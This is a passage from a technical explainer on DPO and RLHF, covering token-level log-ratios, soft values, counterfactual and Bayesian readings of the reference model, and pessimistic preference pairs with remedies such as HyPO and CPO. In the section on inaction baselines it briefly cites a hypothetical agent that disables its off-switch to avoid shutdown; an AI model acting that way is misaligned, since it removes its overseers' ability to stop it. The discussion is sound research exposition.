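A partial answer has a soft value too. The definition is the same, except that the average runs over all the ways in which the reference might finish the answer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use these values to split the implicit reward into tokens. At the optimum,

β · (log-ratio of a token) = (reward for the token) + (soft value after it) − (soft value before it).

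RLHF usually gives the reward only at the end of the response. In that case, β times the log-ratio of an earlier token is the change in soft value the token causes. Nothing follows the last token, so β times its log-ratio is the final reward minus the soft value just before it. Summing these terms over all tokens cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves r(x, y) − V(x).

Suppose answers B and C share their first token and A starts differently. Under the first reference, the shared token has probability 0.40, after which B follows with probability 0.75 and C with 0.25. At β = 1, the soft value is 0.77 before the shared token and 1.36 after it, so the token scores +0.59. The rest of B scores 1 − 1.36 = −0.36, and the rest of C scores 2 − 1.36 = +0.64. B's total is again +0.23, because the negative score for the rest of B partly offsets the positive score for the shared token.

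The split depends on using soft values throughout. Zhang describes an alternative that computes each token's advantage from ordinary mean rewards, and notes that it generally produces a different policy. In the example, the alternative gives the three answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, close to the optimal 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Mean rewards slightly undervalue the shared first token because they leave out what the tuned policy gains by choosing C more often afterwards.

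DPO receives only one label per pair of responses, so token scores would help find which part of a response led to the label. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a job interview with an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and a management position, then computed β times the log-ratio for every token. The scores fell at both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. The formula predicts normal scores after the first error because later tokens are measured against the soft value, which has already dropped.

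They call this result qualitative, and a few coloured summaries can't show how often the scores reveal an error. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) nevertheless uses the same token scores as the advantage signal for further reinforcement learning.

### Preferences as regret

Some recent work treats the advantage as what people judge. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judging an unfinished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. The paper therefore models preferences with regret, which is the soft value before a step minus the value of taking that step and continuing as the model that wrote the text would. For a complete answer nothing remains to continue, and the regret is the implicit reward with its sign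 reversed.

For a partial answer, the regret includes another term, the KL divergence between the later choices of the model that wrote the text and those of the optimal policy. If the reference wrote the text in the earlier example, it earns 1.25 on average after the shared first token, while the soft value at that point is 1.36. The difference of 0.11 lowers the token's score from 0.59 to 0.48. Kim and colleagues say DPO leaves this term out and so implicitly assumes the text came from the policy it is learning.

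"Regret" is a slightly misleading name for this quantity. In everyday use, regret is a shortfall from the best option and can't be negative, but C has a regret of −1.23 in the example. Regret can be negative here because it is measured against a soft value that already has the KL penalty for moving away from the reference subtracted, and a good answer's reward can exceed that value.

In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the regret method won 60.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, while DPO won 44.5%. KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, did better than both, at 63.9%. A version of the regret method without access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers reached 59.9%. That version adds a length-averaged log-probability of the remaining text to the usual log-ratio. The results don't show that people judge by regret,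 and the gain over DPO may come more from this simple term than from any modelling of how the writing model would have continued.

### Before training reaches the optimum

All of these identities hold only if the policy is optimal for the reward in question. When DPO starts from the reference, every log-ratio is initially zero, although the advantages of A, B and C are −0.77, +0.23 and +1.23. Once each reward difference has reached half its proper size, the implicit rewards are −0.31, +0.19 and +0.69. Because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, these are the correct advantages for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, but people's choices reflect different rewards.

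*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the general formula for a policy built from imperfect value estimates. β times the policy's log-ratio equals r − V plus an error for each token. Each error is the difference between the token's estimated value and the sum of its reward and the soft value of what follows. These errors can add up over a long response or partly cancel.

Checking whether the token scores are consistent with each other won't reveal the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that the running values obtained by adding up any policy's log-ratios always agree from token to token, however poorly trained the policy is, so only the reward at the end can reveal an error. They also prove that the running values equal the true values exactly when the policy is optimal and the estimate for the prompt is correct.

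More training doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier case where people compare only A and B, a policy that gives C a probability of 0.90 fits the data perfectly. B's log-ratio under that policy is −1.65, while its true advantage is +0.23.

For any policy, at any stage of training, the average implicit reward over the reference's own samples equals −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), so it starts at zero and is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why preferred answers often become less probable under DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers resemble its own samples. In the summarisation experiment, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell when they fine-tuned the reference this way, and those of the preferred answers stayed above zero when they skipped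 that step. The argument is exact only if the reference has learned the full distribution of preferred answers, which a finite dataset can't guarantee. Still, a negative implicit reward on preferred answers doesn't prove that training has failed, since an optimal policy could produce one too.

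## In what sense the reference model is a counterfactual

Suppose the tuned policy in the three-answer example responds with C. The log-ratio compares how likely C was under the tuned policy and under the reference. These probabilities are 0.343 and 0.10, so the log-ratio is 1.23. It does not depend on which answer the reference would have given on that occasion.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates these questions using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. Association, the lowest level, covers patterns in observed data. Intervention means changing part of a system and observing how its outputs change overall. A counterfactual is what would have happened in one past case if something had been different. Swapping the tuned model for the reference is an intervention, and the probability of C after the swap describes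 what the reference does over many runs. The log-ratio is therefore interventional, even though it refers to a single response.

### Keeping the same random numbers

A counterfactual about one occasion must hold something fixed when the model changes. Ravfogel and colleagues hold fixed the random numbers used in sampling, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) independently do the same in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to the log-probability of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, each option is picked with exactly its original probability. Because all the randomness is in these numbers, one can run a different model with the same numbers to see what it would have produced.

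The table does this for one set of noise values, treating each whole answer as a single draw.

| Answer | Noise | Tuned log-probability + noise | Reference log-probability + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.78 | −0.01 |
| B | −0.2 | −1.17 | −1.40 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.07 | −1.30 |

The tuned policy outputs C, but with the same noise the reference would have output A. If the noise for C had been 3.0, both would have output C.

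Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator so they can replay the sampling noise exactly. In one experiment, they changed the text and kept the model fixed. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and generated the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it kept the old wording for longer, but the ending changed from loneliness to a reunion with the captain's lost love.

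Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model, which is closer to the comparison with a reference. Their method also works on text whose noise nobody saved. If the output was C, they draw noise at random from the combinations that make C win and run the other model on it. They had Llama 3 continue the openings of Wikipedia sentences, then asked what Llama 3 Instruct would have written instead. In one case, the original continuation described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the counterfactual described him as a politician. The method works just as well in reverse, from the tuned model to the untuned one. Averaged over all the noise that could have produced answer C, the reference would have given A 58% of the time, B 13% and C 29%.

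These percentages depend on the sampler's internal workings, which we cannot determine from its outputs, however many we collect. Another standard sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the one where a single random number lands. It produces outputs with the same probabilities but has different counterfactuals, which also depend on the order of the options along the line.

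| What the two models share | Reference would have given A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| One random number, order A, B, C | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| One random number, order B, A, C | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The log-ratio of C is 1.23 in every row.

Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise for its counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this property with two tokens whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If the sampler picked the first token before the change, it must pick it again afterwards, because that token has become more likely. Also, if each option receives independent noise from the same distribution, as in a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. This reason rests more on convenience and precedent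 than on a discovery about language models. Other mechanisms are also counterfactually stable, and Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge an argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

The log-ratio limits how often the reference could have given the same response as the tuned policy. The reference gives C 10% of the time, so both models can give C on the same occasion at most 10% of the time. The tuned policy gives C 34.3% of the time, so the reference can match it on at most 0.10/0.343 = 29% of those occasions. In general, if a response has a positive log-ratio L, the chance that the reference would have produced the same response is at most e^(−L), whichever sampler is used. For the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, with a typical log-ratio of 10, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. A high log-ratio therefore shows that the reference would almost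 certainly have written something else, but it doesn't determine what the reference would have written.

In DPO, there may be no sampling event to ask a counterfactual question about, because the responses in a preference dataset often come from people or from models other than the tuned policy and the reference. We can still compute their log-ratios. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, addresses the missing sampling noise by using a language model as a stand-in for the writer and recovering the noise that would have made the model produce the text. This noise is specific to the stand-in, so a different model would yield different noise for the same essay.

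### The prefix problem

A response is sampled one token at a time, and the reference model scores each token given the tokens the tuned policy has already generated. Each token's ratio therefore reflects what the reference would generate next after the tuned policy's text, rather than what it would have generated from the start.

Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is edible. The reference begins its answer with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, while the tuned policy begins with "No" 90% of the time. After "No", both continue with "it is poisonous" with probability 0.8. The log-ratio is log 9 = 2.20 for "No" and zero for the continuation. The zero compares the two policies given that the answer already begins with "No". It doesn't mean that the reference would probably have called the mushroom poisonous, since it gives that answer only 8% of the time when it starts from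 the prompt.

The total is unaffected, because the whole answer has a probability of 0.72 under the tuned policy and 0.08 under the reference, and log(0.72/0.08) is again 2.20. The problem arises only when one reads individual token scores as a comparison with the reference's own response. The split of the implicit reward into tokens, discussed above, doesn't have this problem, because each of its soft values is already conditioned on the preceding text.

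When the reference model generates a counterfactual string, it continues after the first token from its own earlier tokens rather than the tuned model's. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences in token choice quickly accumulate into a different text. The tenth token of one response may then have no counterpart in the other, so scoring the tuned response token by token against the reference's own response would make little sense.

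### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who study the side effects of artificial agents have had to make a similar choice. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study agents that move around small grids and lose reward for disturbing their surroundings. The penalty measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and the choice of baseline changes what the agent learns.

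The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it if the agent leaves the dish alone. Eating the sushi can't be undone and counts as a deviation from the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to push the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. But it creates another problem, called offsetting, which can arise when an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

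*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Saving the vase then incurs a penalty only once.

A response written entirely by the reference model resembles the inaction baseline, and a token's log-ratio resembles the stepwise baseline. In the mushroom example, the tuned policy is penalized once for "No" and can then explain the danger without further penalty. If training compared every later token with the reference's own response, the policy could reduce its penalty by drifting back towards cooking advice, much as an agent could by putting the vase back. The resemblance is limited because a reference model acts. Krakovna and colleagues allow the baseline to follow any fixed policy, but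 the one they use never acts.

Stepwise baselines have a weakness that log-ratios lack. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent loses almost nothing by skipping this action at the first step, because it can still disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250 at their usual settings. The remedy is to simulate what follows from each alternative and compare the results. Log-ratios measure only probabilities, so their one-step comparisons add up exactly to the comparison for the whole response and don't need this remedy.

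Krakovna and colleagues' side-effect penalty instead compares how many states the agent can still reach, and Turner and colleagues' compares how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Both penalties need a model or a learned estimate of what actions lead to.

### The counterfactual baseline in multi-agent learning

Teams of agents that share a single reward face the problem of credit, since a good result doesn't show who contributed to it. One old solution, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without the agent. Foerster and colleagues built on this idea in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which presents a method called COMA. COMA keeps the other agents' actions as they were and averages over what this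 agent might have done. In the notation of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), slightly simplified, agent n's advantage is

A^n = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π^n(b) · Q(s, (a^(−n), b)),

where Q is the expected reward of a joint action in situation s, a is what the team did, a^(−n) is what the others did, and b runs over the actions open to agent n.

Suppose two robots have to lift a crate together for a reward of 8. One has lifted its end. The other lifts with probability 0.25 and otherwise waits, which earns nothing. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.25 × 8 = 2, so lifting has an advantage of 6 and waiting has an advantage of −2. If the first robot hadn't lifted, the reward would be zero whatever the second robot did, so both of the second robot's actions would have an advantage of zero.

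COMA's baseline is called counterfactual, but it averages over the agent's possible actions and doesn't try to determine which one the agent would have taken. In this respect, COMA is closer than the Gumbel method to the comparison with a reference. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a response's reward minus the reference's average reward on the same prompt. The implicit reward of an optimal policy approaches this difference as β grows. But COMA subtracts one estimated value from another, while the log-ratio contains no value estimate and isn't guaranteed to equal a difference in value before training reaches the optimum.

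### Paraphrases and consequences

Comparing the probabilities of exact wordings can misrepresent how much training changed the meaning of a model's answers. Suppose the reference model answers yes to a question 80% of the time, using 20 wordings with probability 0.04 each, and answers no in a single wording the other 20% of the time. If training keeps the same split between yes and no but concentrates yes on one wording, that wording goes from 0.04 to 0.80, a log-ratio of 3.0, even though the probability of answering yes hasn't changed. Conversely, if training leaves that wording at 0.04 but moves all the probability of the other 19 to no, the wording's log-ratio is zero even though the probability of answering yes has fallen from 80% to 4%.

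Grouping responses by meaning can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so a small divergence guarantees that the balance of meanings has hardly changed. In this respect the divergence is more reliable than a single log-ratio. A large divergence, however, may reflect only a new style. In the case where training settles on one wording, the divergence is 2.40 nats over wordings but zero over meanings.

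*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to counterfactuals that keep the noise of each token. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Keeping the token noise makes "2" more likely, so the cautious agent becomes reckless. The paper's method instead classifies the action as cautious or courageous, carries that classification over to the new scene, and looks for an action that fits it. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this preserved the meaning better than the token method of Ravfogel and colleagues.

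The log-ratio avoids the problem with option numbers, because both models score the same text after the same prompt, but it still has the problem with paraphrases. One could compute a log-ratio for a meaning by adding up each model's probabilities for all responses that share it, but someone would have to decide which responses those are. Pona and colleagues leave this decision to experts or another language model, and warn that using too few categories loses important differences while using too many makes the result hard to interpret.

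The log-ratio also does not measure a response's consequences. Suppose a tuned policy doubles both the probability of opening with "Hi" and the probability of writing 50 mg where the correct dose is 5 mg. Both changes have a log-ratio of 0.69. A side-effect penalty of the kind Krakovna and colleagues use would depend on what happened to the patient. In RLHF, only the reward can distinguish the two changes.

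This remains true when a language model acts as an agent, such as by running commands and reading the results. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the KL-regularized objective for trajectories, the complete records of an agent's runs. A trajectory's probability is the product of the agent's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each response. Both policies act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' trajectory probabilities. A command that deletes a file and one that lists it add the same amount to the penalty if training has made both more likely by the same factor.

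### The reference as a prior

The papers on Gumbel noise, inaction and COMA all use the word "counterfactual" for their own methods. Applying it to the reference model in RLHF or DPO is an interpretation, which includes the parallels drawn above with vases and robots. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the penalised objective without needing to ask what would have happened otherwise. Other interpretations of the same formula stay closer to that derivation.

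*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) develops the idea, mentioned earlier, that the reference is a Bayesian prior. The factor exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, the probabilities after updating on that evidence. For the three answers at β = 1, the prior is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the evidence favours C over A by 7.4 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives the same 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 as before. An answer's log-ratio measures how far the evidence has raised or lowered its probability.

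A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, and a weak one to treating the observation almost as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues say the evidence is the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward. This is not an observation in the ordinary sense, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* uses the more cautious term "pseudo-likelihood".

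On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is there to make a whole distribution the target of training. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They add that some methods approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning and still work well, and conclude that matching a distribution explains the success of RLHF more than maximising reward does.

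Their reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Suppose the only requirement is that a model never curses, and 5% of the reference's responses contain a curse. The posterior removes those and raises the probability of every other response by a factor of 1/0.95, a log-ratio of about 0.05. One can train a model towards this target, or sample from the reference and discard any response with a curse. A bad result may come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* adds the method of sampling from the reference and imitating each response with a weight of exp(r/β). It also cautions that practical RLHF algorithms don't necessarily reach the posterior.

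Korbak and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't explain why the expected reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The theory also doesn't single out an alternative response for comparison, because a prior describes only how likely the model was to write each response before the update.

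### The log-ratio as information gained

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution over texts to represent what one would have to learn about a text for the reference's probabilities to turn into the tuned policy's. To compute this distribution, they divide each text's probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the reference, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

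| Answer | Tuned / reference, first reference | Rescaled | Tuned / reference, swapped reference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.26 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| C | 3.43 | 0.67 | 1.38 | 0.67 |

Swapping the reference's probabilities for A and C, as in the previous section, lowers every ratio, but rescaling removes the difference and leaves a distribution that depends only on the rewards and β. If an update makes safe sentences more likely, this distribution describes safe sentences, whatever the model wrote before. The definition requires the information to be about the text alone, so it allows "mathematically correct" but not "better than what the reference usually writes". This reading therefore leaves out the part of the log-ratio that the counterfactual reading emphasises.

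Won and colleagues use this idea to ask when DPO's reward is the right one. They assume that preferred responses come from the reference and rejected ones from a weaker policy, and that the step from the weaker policy to the reference carries the same kind of information as the step from the reference to the target. Under these conditions, they prove that β times the log-ratio, plus a constant, is the only form of reward that makes preference training recover the target. In a synthetic experiment that met the conditions, DPO came closer to the target than four other losses, which is consistent with the proof. The assumptions are strong, since the data must also cover every possible response. But on real instruction-following datasets, Won and colleagues still find that preferences are better explained as describing the change from the reference than as describing the target directly.

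This view also gives another explanation of why the probability of preferred responses falls. Learning information concentrated on a few texts sharpens the policy, while learning information spread over many texts flattens it. Flattening lowers the probability of responses that were already likely under the reference model, including the preferred ones. Won and colleagues find the flattening kind of information in ordinary instruction-following data. They report that it seems to help with following instructions, while the sharpening kind helps with questions that require factual knowledge.

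## When the reference prefers the worse answer

The log-ratio measures how far training has moved a response's probability, so a response can have a high implicit reward even if the tuned policy seldom gives it. Suppose the reference gives a bad answer with probability 0.60 and a good one with probability 0.03, and training changes these to 0.40 and 0.15. At β = 1, the implicit reward is −0.41 for the bad answer and +1.61 for the good one. DPO's formula predicts that a person would choose the good answer 88% of the time, but the policy still gives the bad answer 2.7 times as often as the good one.

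This pair has a reference margin of about −3 and a policy margin of about −1. It is a pessimistic pair, meaning that the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Training has to raise the margin by about 3 nats before the policy prefers the chosen response, but the implicit reward ranks the two correctly after any increase in the margin.

### How well trained models rank

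In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to score a model on preference pairs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The pair above counts as correct under reward accuracy but incorrect under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference.

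Publicly available chat models were tested for ranking accuracy on 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets. Most of the models scored below 60% on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which the share of raters behind each preference is available.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | With log-probabilities averaged per token | Accuracy after perfect training (median over β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
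| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The last column gives the score a model would get if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective exactly. Chen and colleagues compute it from the reference margin and the share of raters who prefer each response. If 90% of raters prefer one response, the log-odds are 2.2, so at β = 0.1 exact optimisation would raise the margin by 22 nats. When all raters agree, the formula gives an infinite margin, so Chen and colleagues replace 100% with a slightly smaller share.

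Length partly explains why scores of 40% fall below chance. People usually choose the longer response, and longer responses have lower log-probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities per token raises the scores to just above 50%. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to sample from a length-averaged distribution, so the higher scores don't describe what the models generate.

To see how DPO changes the rankings, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with three random seeds each, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily and the gaps between implicit rewards widened. But when validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement was on pairs the reference already ranked correctly.

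The average loss can fall while the policy keeps many of the reference's wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(−β · reference margin). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.55 for a pair with a reference margin of −3, to 0.31 for a margin of −10, and to 0.007 for a margin of −50. A pair with a reference margin of +10 stays in the right order even if its loss rises to 1.31.

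It is less clear how much harm a wrong ranking does. A response of several hundred tokens has a negligible probability, so the policy will almost never write either response in a pair word for word. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the win rate, which is how often a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's responses to a baseline's. The two rose together early in DPO training. Once the weights had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

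### Premature satisfaction

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the uncorrected pairs to the weight in DPO's gradient, which shrinks as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. At β = 1, with a reference margin of −3, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to σ(−2), or about 0.12, when the policy margin reaches −1. The policy still prefers the rejected answer at that point, but the pair has lost three quarters of its initial weight. When the two answers become equally probable, the weight is about 0.05. The paper calls this early loss of weight "premature satisfaction".

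The size of the effect depends heavily on β. For the same pair at β = 0.1, the weight has fallen only to 0.45. But reference margins in real data are often much larger than 3 nats, because they add up over whole responses. Yang and colleagues measured them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of about 47. When the policy margin reaches zero, a pair with a reference margin of −47 has a weight of 0.009 at β = 0.1 and 0.38 at β = 0.01. Both settings are common, so premature satisfaction can be a serious obstacle or a mild one depending on which is used.

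Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that a better reference would reduce the problem but not remove it. They computed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs, about 61,000 comparisons based on AI feedback, for three Llama-3-8B models: the pretrained model, an SFT model, and a model trained further with SimPO, whose loss has no reference model. The stronger models were pessimistic less often, but even the SimPO model was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs. Some of these may be pairs in which the preferred response is simply longer, because the margins are not corrected for length, whereas SimPO trains on log-probabilities averaged per token.

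### Clipping the reference margin

The remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β · (policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) ).

The loss changes only when the reference prefers the worse answer. It then treats the reference as having no preference between the two answers, and it keeps pushing the policy strongly until the policy prefers the better one. The table shows the weights at β = 1 for a pair with a reference margin of −3.

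| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

In the cleanest test, HyPO and DPO both started from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model, which also served as the reference, and used identical settings with β = 0.01. The final ranking accuracy was 60.4% for HyPO and 55.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate was 28.8% for HyPO and 24.3% for DPO. A common alternative, DPO with an added SFT loss on the preferred responses, reached 26.1%. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO.

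The full version of HyPO has a larger reported gain, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two model families and two benchmarks. But it also uses a SimPO-tuned model as its reference and requires every margin to exceed its target by a further 10 nats, and the DPO baseline has neither change. For the Llama-3-8B model above, the full version reaches a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, which is 10.4 points above DPO. Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of those points. With only clipping, HyPO has a lower length-controlled win rate than SimPO's 30.7%, although its raw win rate is higher.

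Clipping moves the optimum away from that of the penalised objective. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. People choose the better answer 73% of the time. In those labels, HyPO replaces the reference margin of −1.10 with zero. In the other 27%, people choose the answer the reference also favours, so HyPO leaves the margin at +1.10. At β = 1, HyPO's loss is lowest at a policy margin of 0.76 for the better answer, compared with −0.10 for DPO.

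| Policy | Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | KL | Reward − KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| DPO and RLHF optimum | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| HyPO optimum | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

HyPO earns more reward, but the added divergence nearly cancels the gain, and its policy scores barely better than the untrained reference on the penalised objective. This matters to anyone who wanted the penalty as protection against bad labels, though not to someone who trusts the preferences completely, because clipping removes the penalty exactly where the reference and the label disagree. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference is right and the label is wrong, HyPO may amplify the error more than DPO would.

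### The dispute over equivalence

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from pessimistic pairs. They argue that DPO's derivation assumes the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the margin equation, this requires

reference margin > −(reward difference) / β

for every pair. Where the condition fails, they say, the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives. RLHF seeks the best balance of reward and divergence, while DPO seeks any advantage over the reference and can settle among policies that have improved on the reference but still prefer the worse answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, they find that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition.

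The two-answer prompt above violates the condition, yet DPO and RLHF have the same optimum there, as they did for answers B and C earlier. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds whichever answer the reference prefers, provided the labels occur in the proportions the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Perfectly optimising either objective then multiplies the reference's odds between two answers by the 1/β power of the raters' odds.

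In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of the optimal margin. They argue instead that the objectives differ because the DPO loss always decreases as the policy margin grows, so its optimum lies at infinity, while the RLHF optimum is finite. As explained earlier, this is true only for a pair whose labels all agree.

The condition also fails when all the labels agree. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with the higher score, even when the scores differ by only 1. DPO's optimal margin is then infinite, while the optimal margin for RLHF trained on the same scores is the reference margin plus 1/β. The two methods differ in this way whether the reference margin is +3 or −3. The equivalence therefore depends on whether the labels reflect the size of the reward difference, not on the sign of the optimal margin.

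The violation rate may also be too high. The average reward difference divided by β was 0.20 in their data, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the better answer 50.5% of the time. If they choose it more often than that, the true rewards must be further apart, and fewer pairs violate the condition. The correction might not be large, since even a reward difference of 1 would only make up for reference margins down to −10, and the margins have a standard deviation of 47.

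At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight of 1/2, however negative its reference margin. Yang and colleagues also argue that the gradient is small when this margin is very negative, which is wrong at that point. A pair that starts at −47 needs a larger change before the policy prefers the better answer, and its weight may become too small before that happens.

A narrower version of their objection holds for ordinary training runs. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets have one rater per pair or include only the majority's choice. Most pairs therefore appear in only one order, so DPO has no finite target for their margins. For strongly pessimistic pairs, training usually stops with the worse answer still more likely, and there is no reason to expect it to stop at the RLHF optimum.

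Switching to RLHF wouldn't correct these rankings. With a reference margin of −47, a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum has a margin of −37, which still favours the worse answer. Yang and colleagues accept this outcome in RLHF as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. Anyone who wants the preferred answer to be more likely in every pair therefore disagrees with the penalised objective, whichever algorithm optimises it, and has to lower β, change the reference or change the objective.

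### Requiring a positive margin

Yang and colleagues change the objective. Their constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to γ times the average policy margin over the dataset. The resulting loss is DPO's, except that it subtracts

γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

inside σ, so the weight stays high for longer. A large enough γ guarantees a positive margin for every pair at the optimum. Read literally, the formula gives absurd numbers for long responses. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each would make the subtracted term larger than 10^29 at the γ of 0.25 they recommend, and the weight would then stay at 1 throughout training. A working version presumably uses some rescaled probability.

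On AlpacaEval 2.0, CPO scored only slightly higher than DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% compared with 25.1%. The gap was larger on Arena-Hard, where CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. It became much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, used the result as both reference and starting point, and then trained on the rest of the data with the correct labels. CPO then had length-controlled win rates of 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This is good evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference, but it doesn't show that DPO has departed from RLHF, because RLHF would also have penalized moving away from the damaged model.

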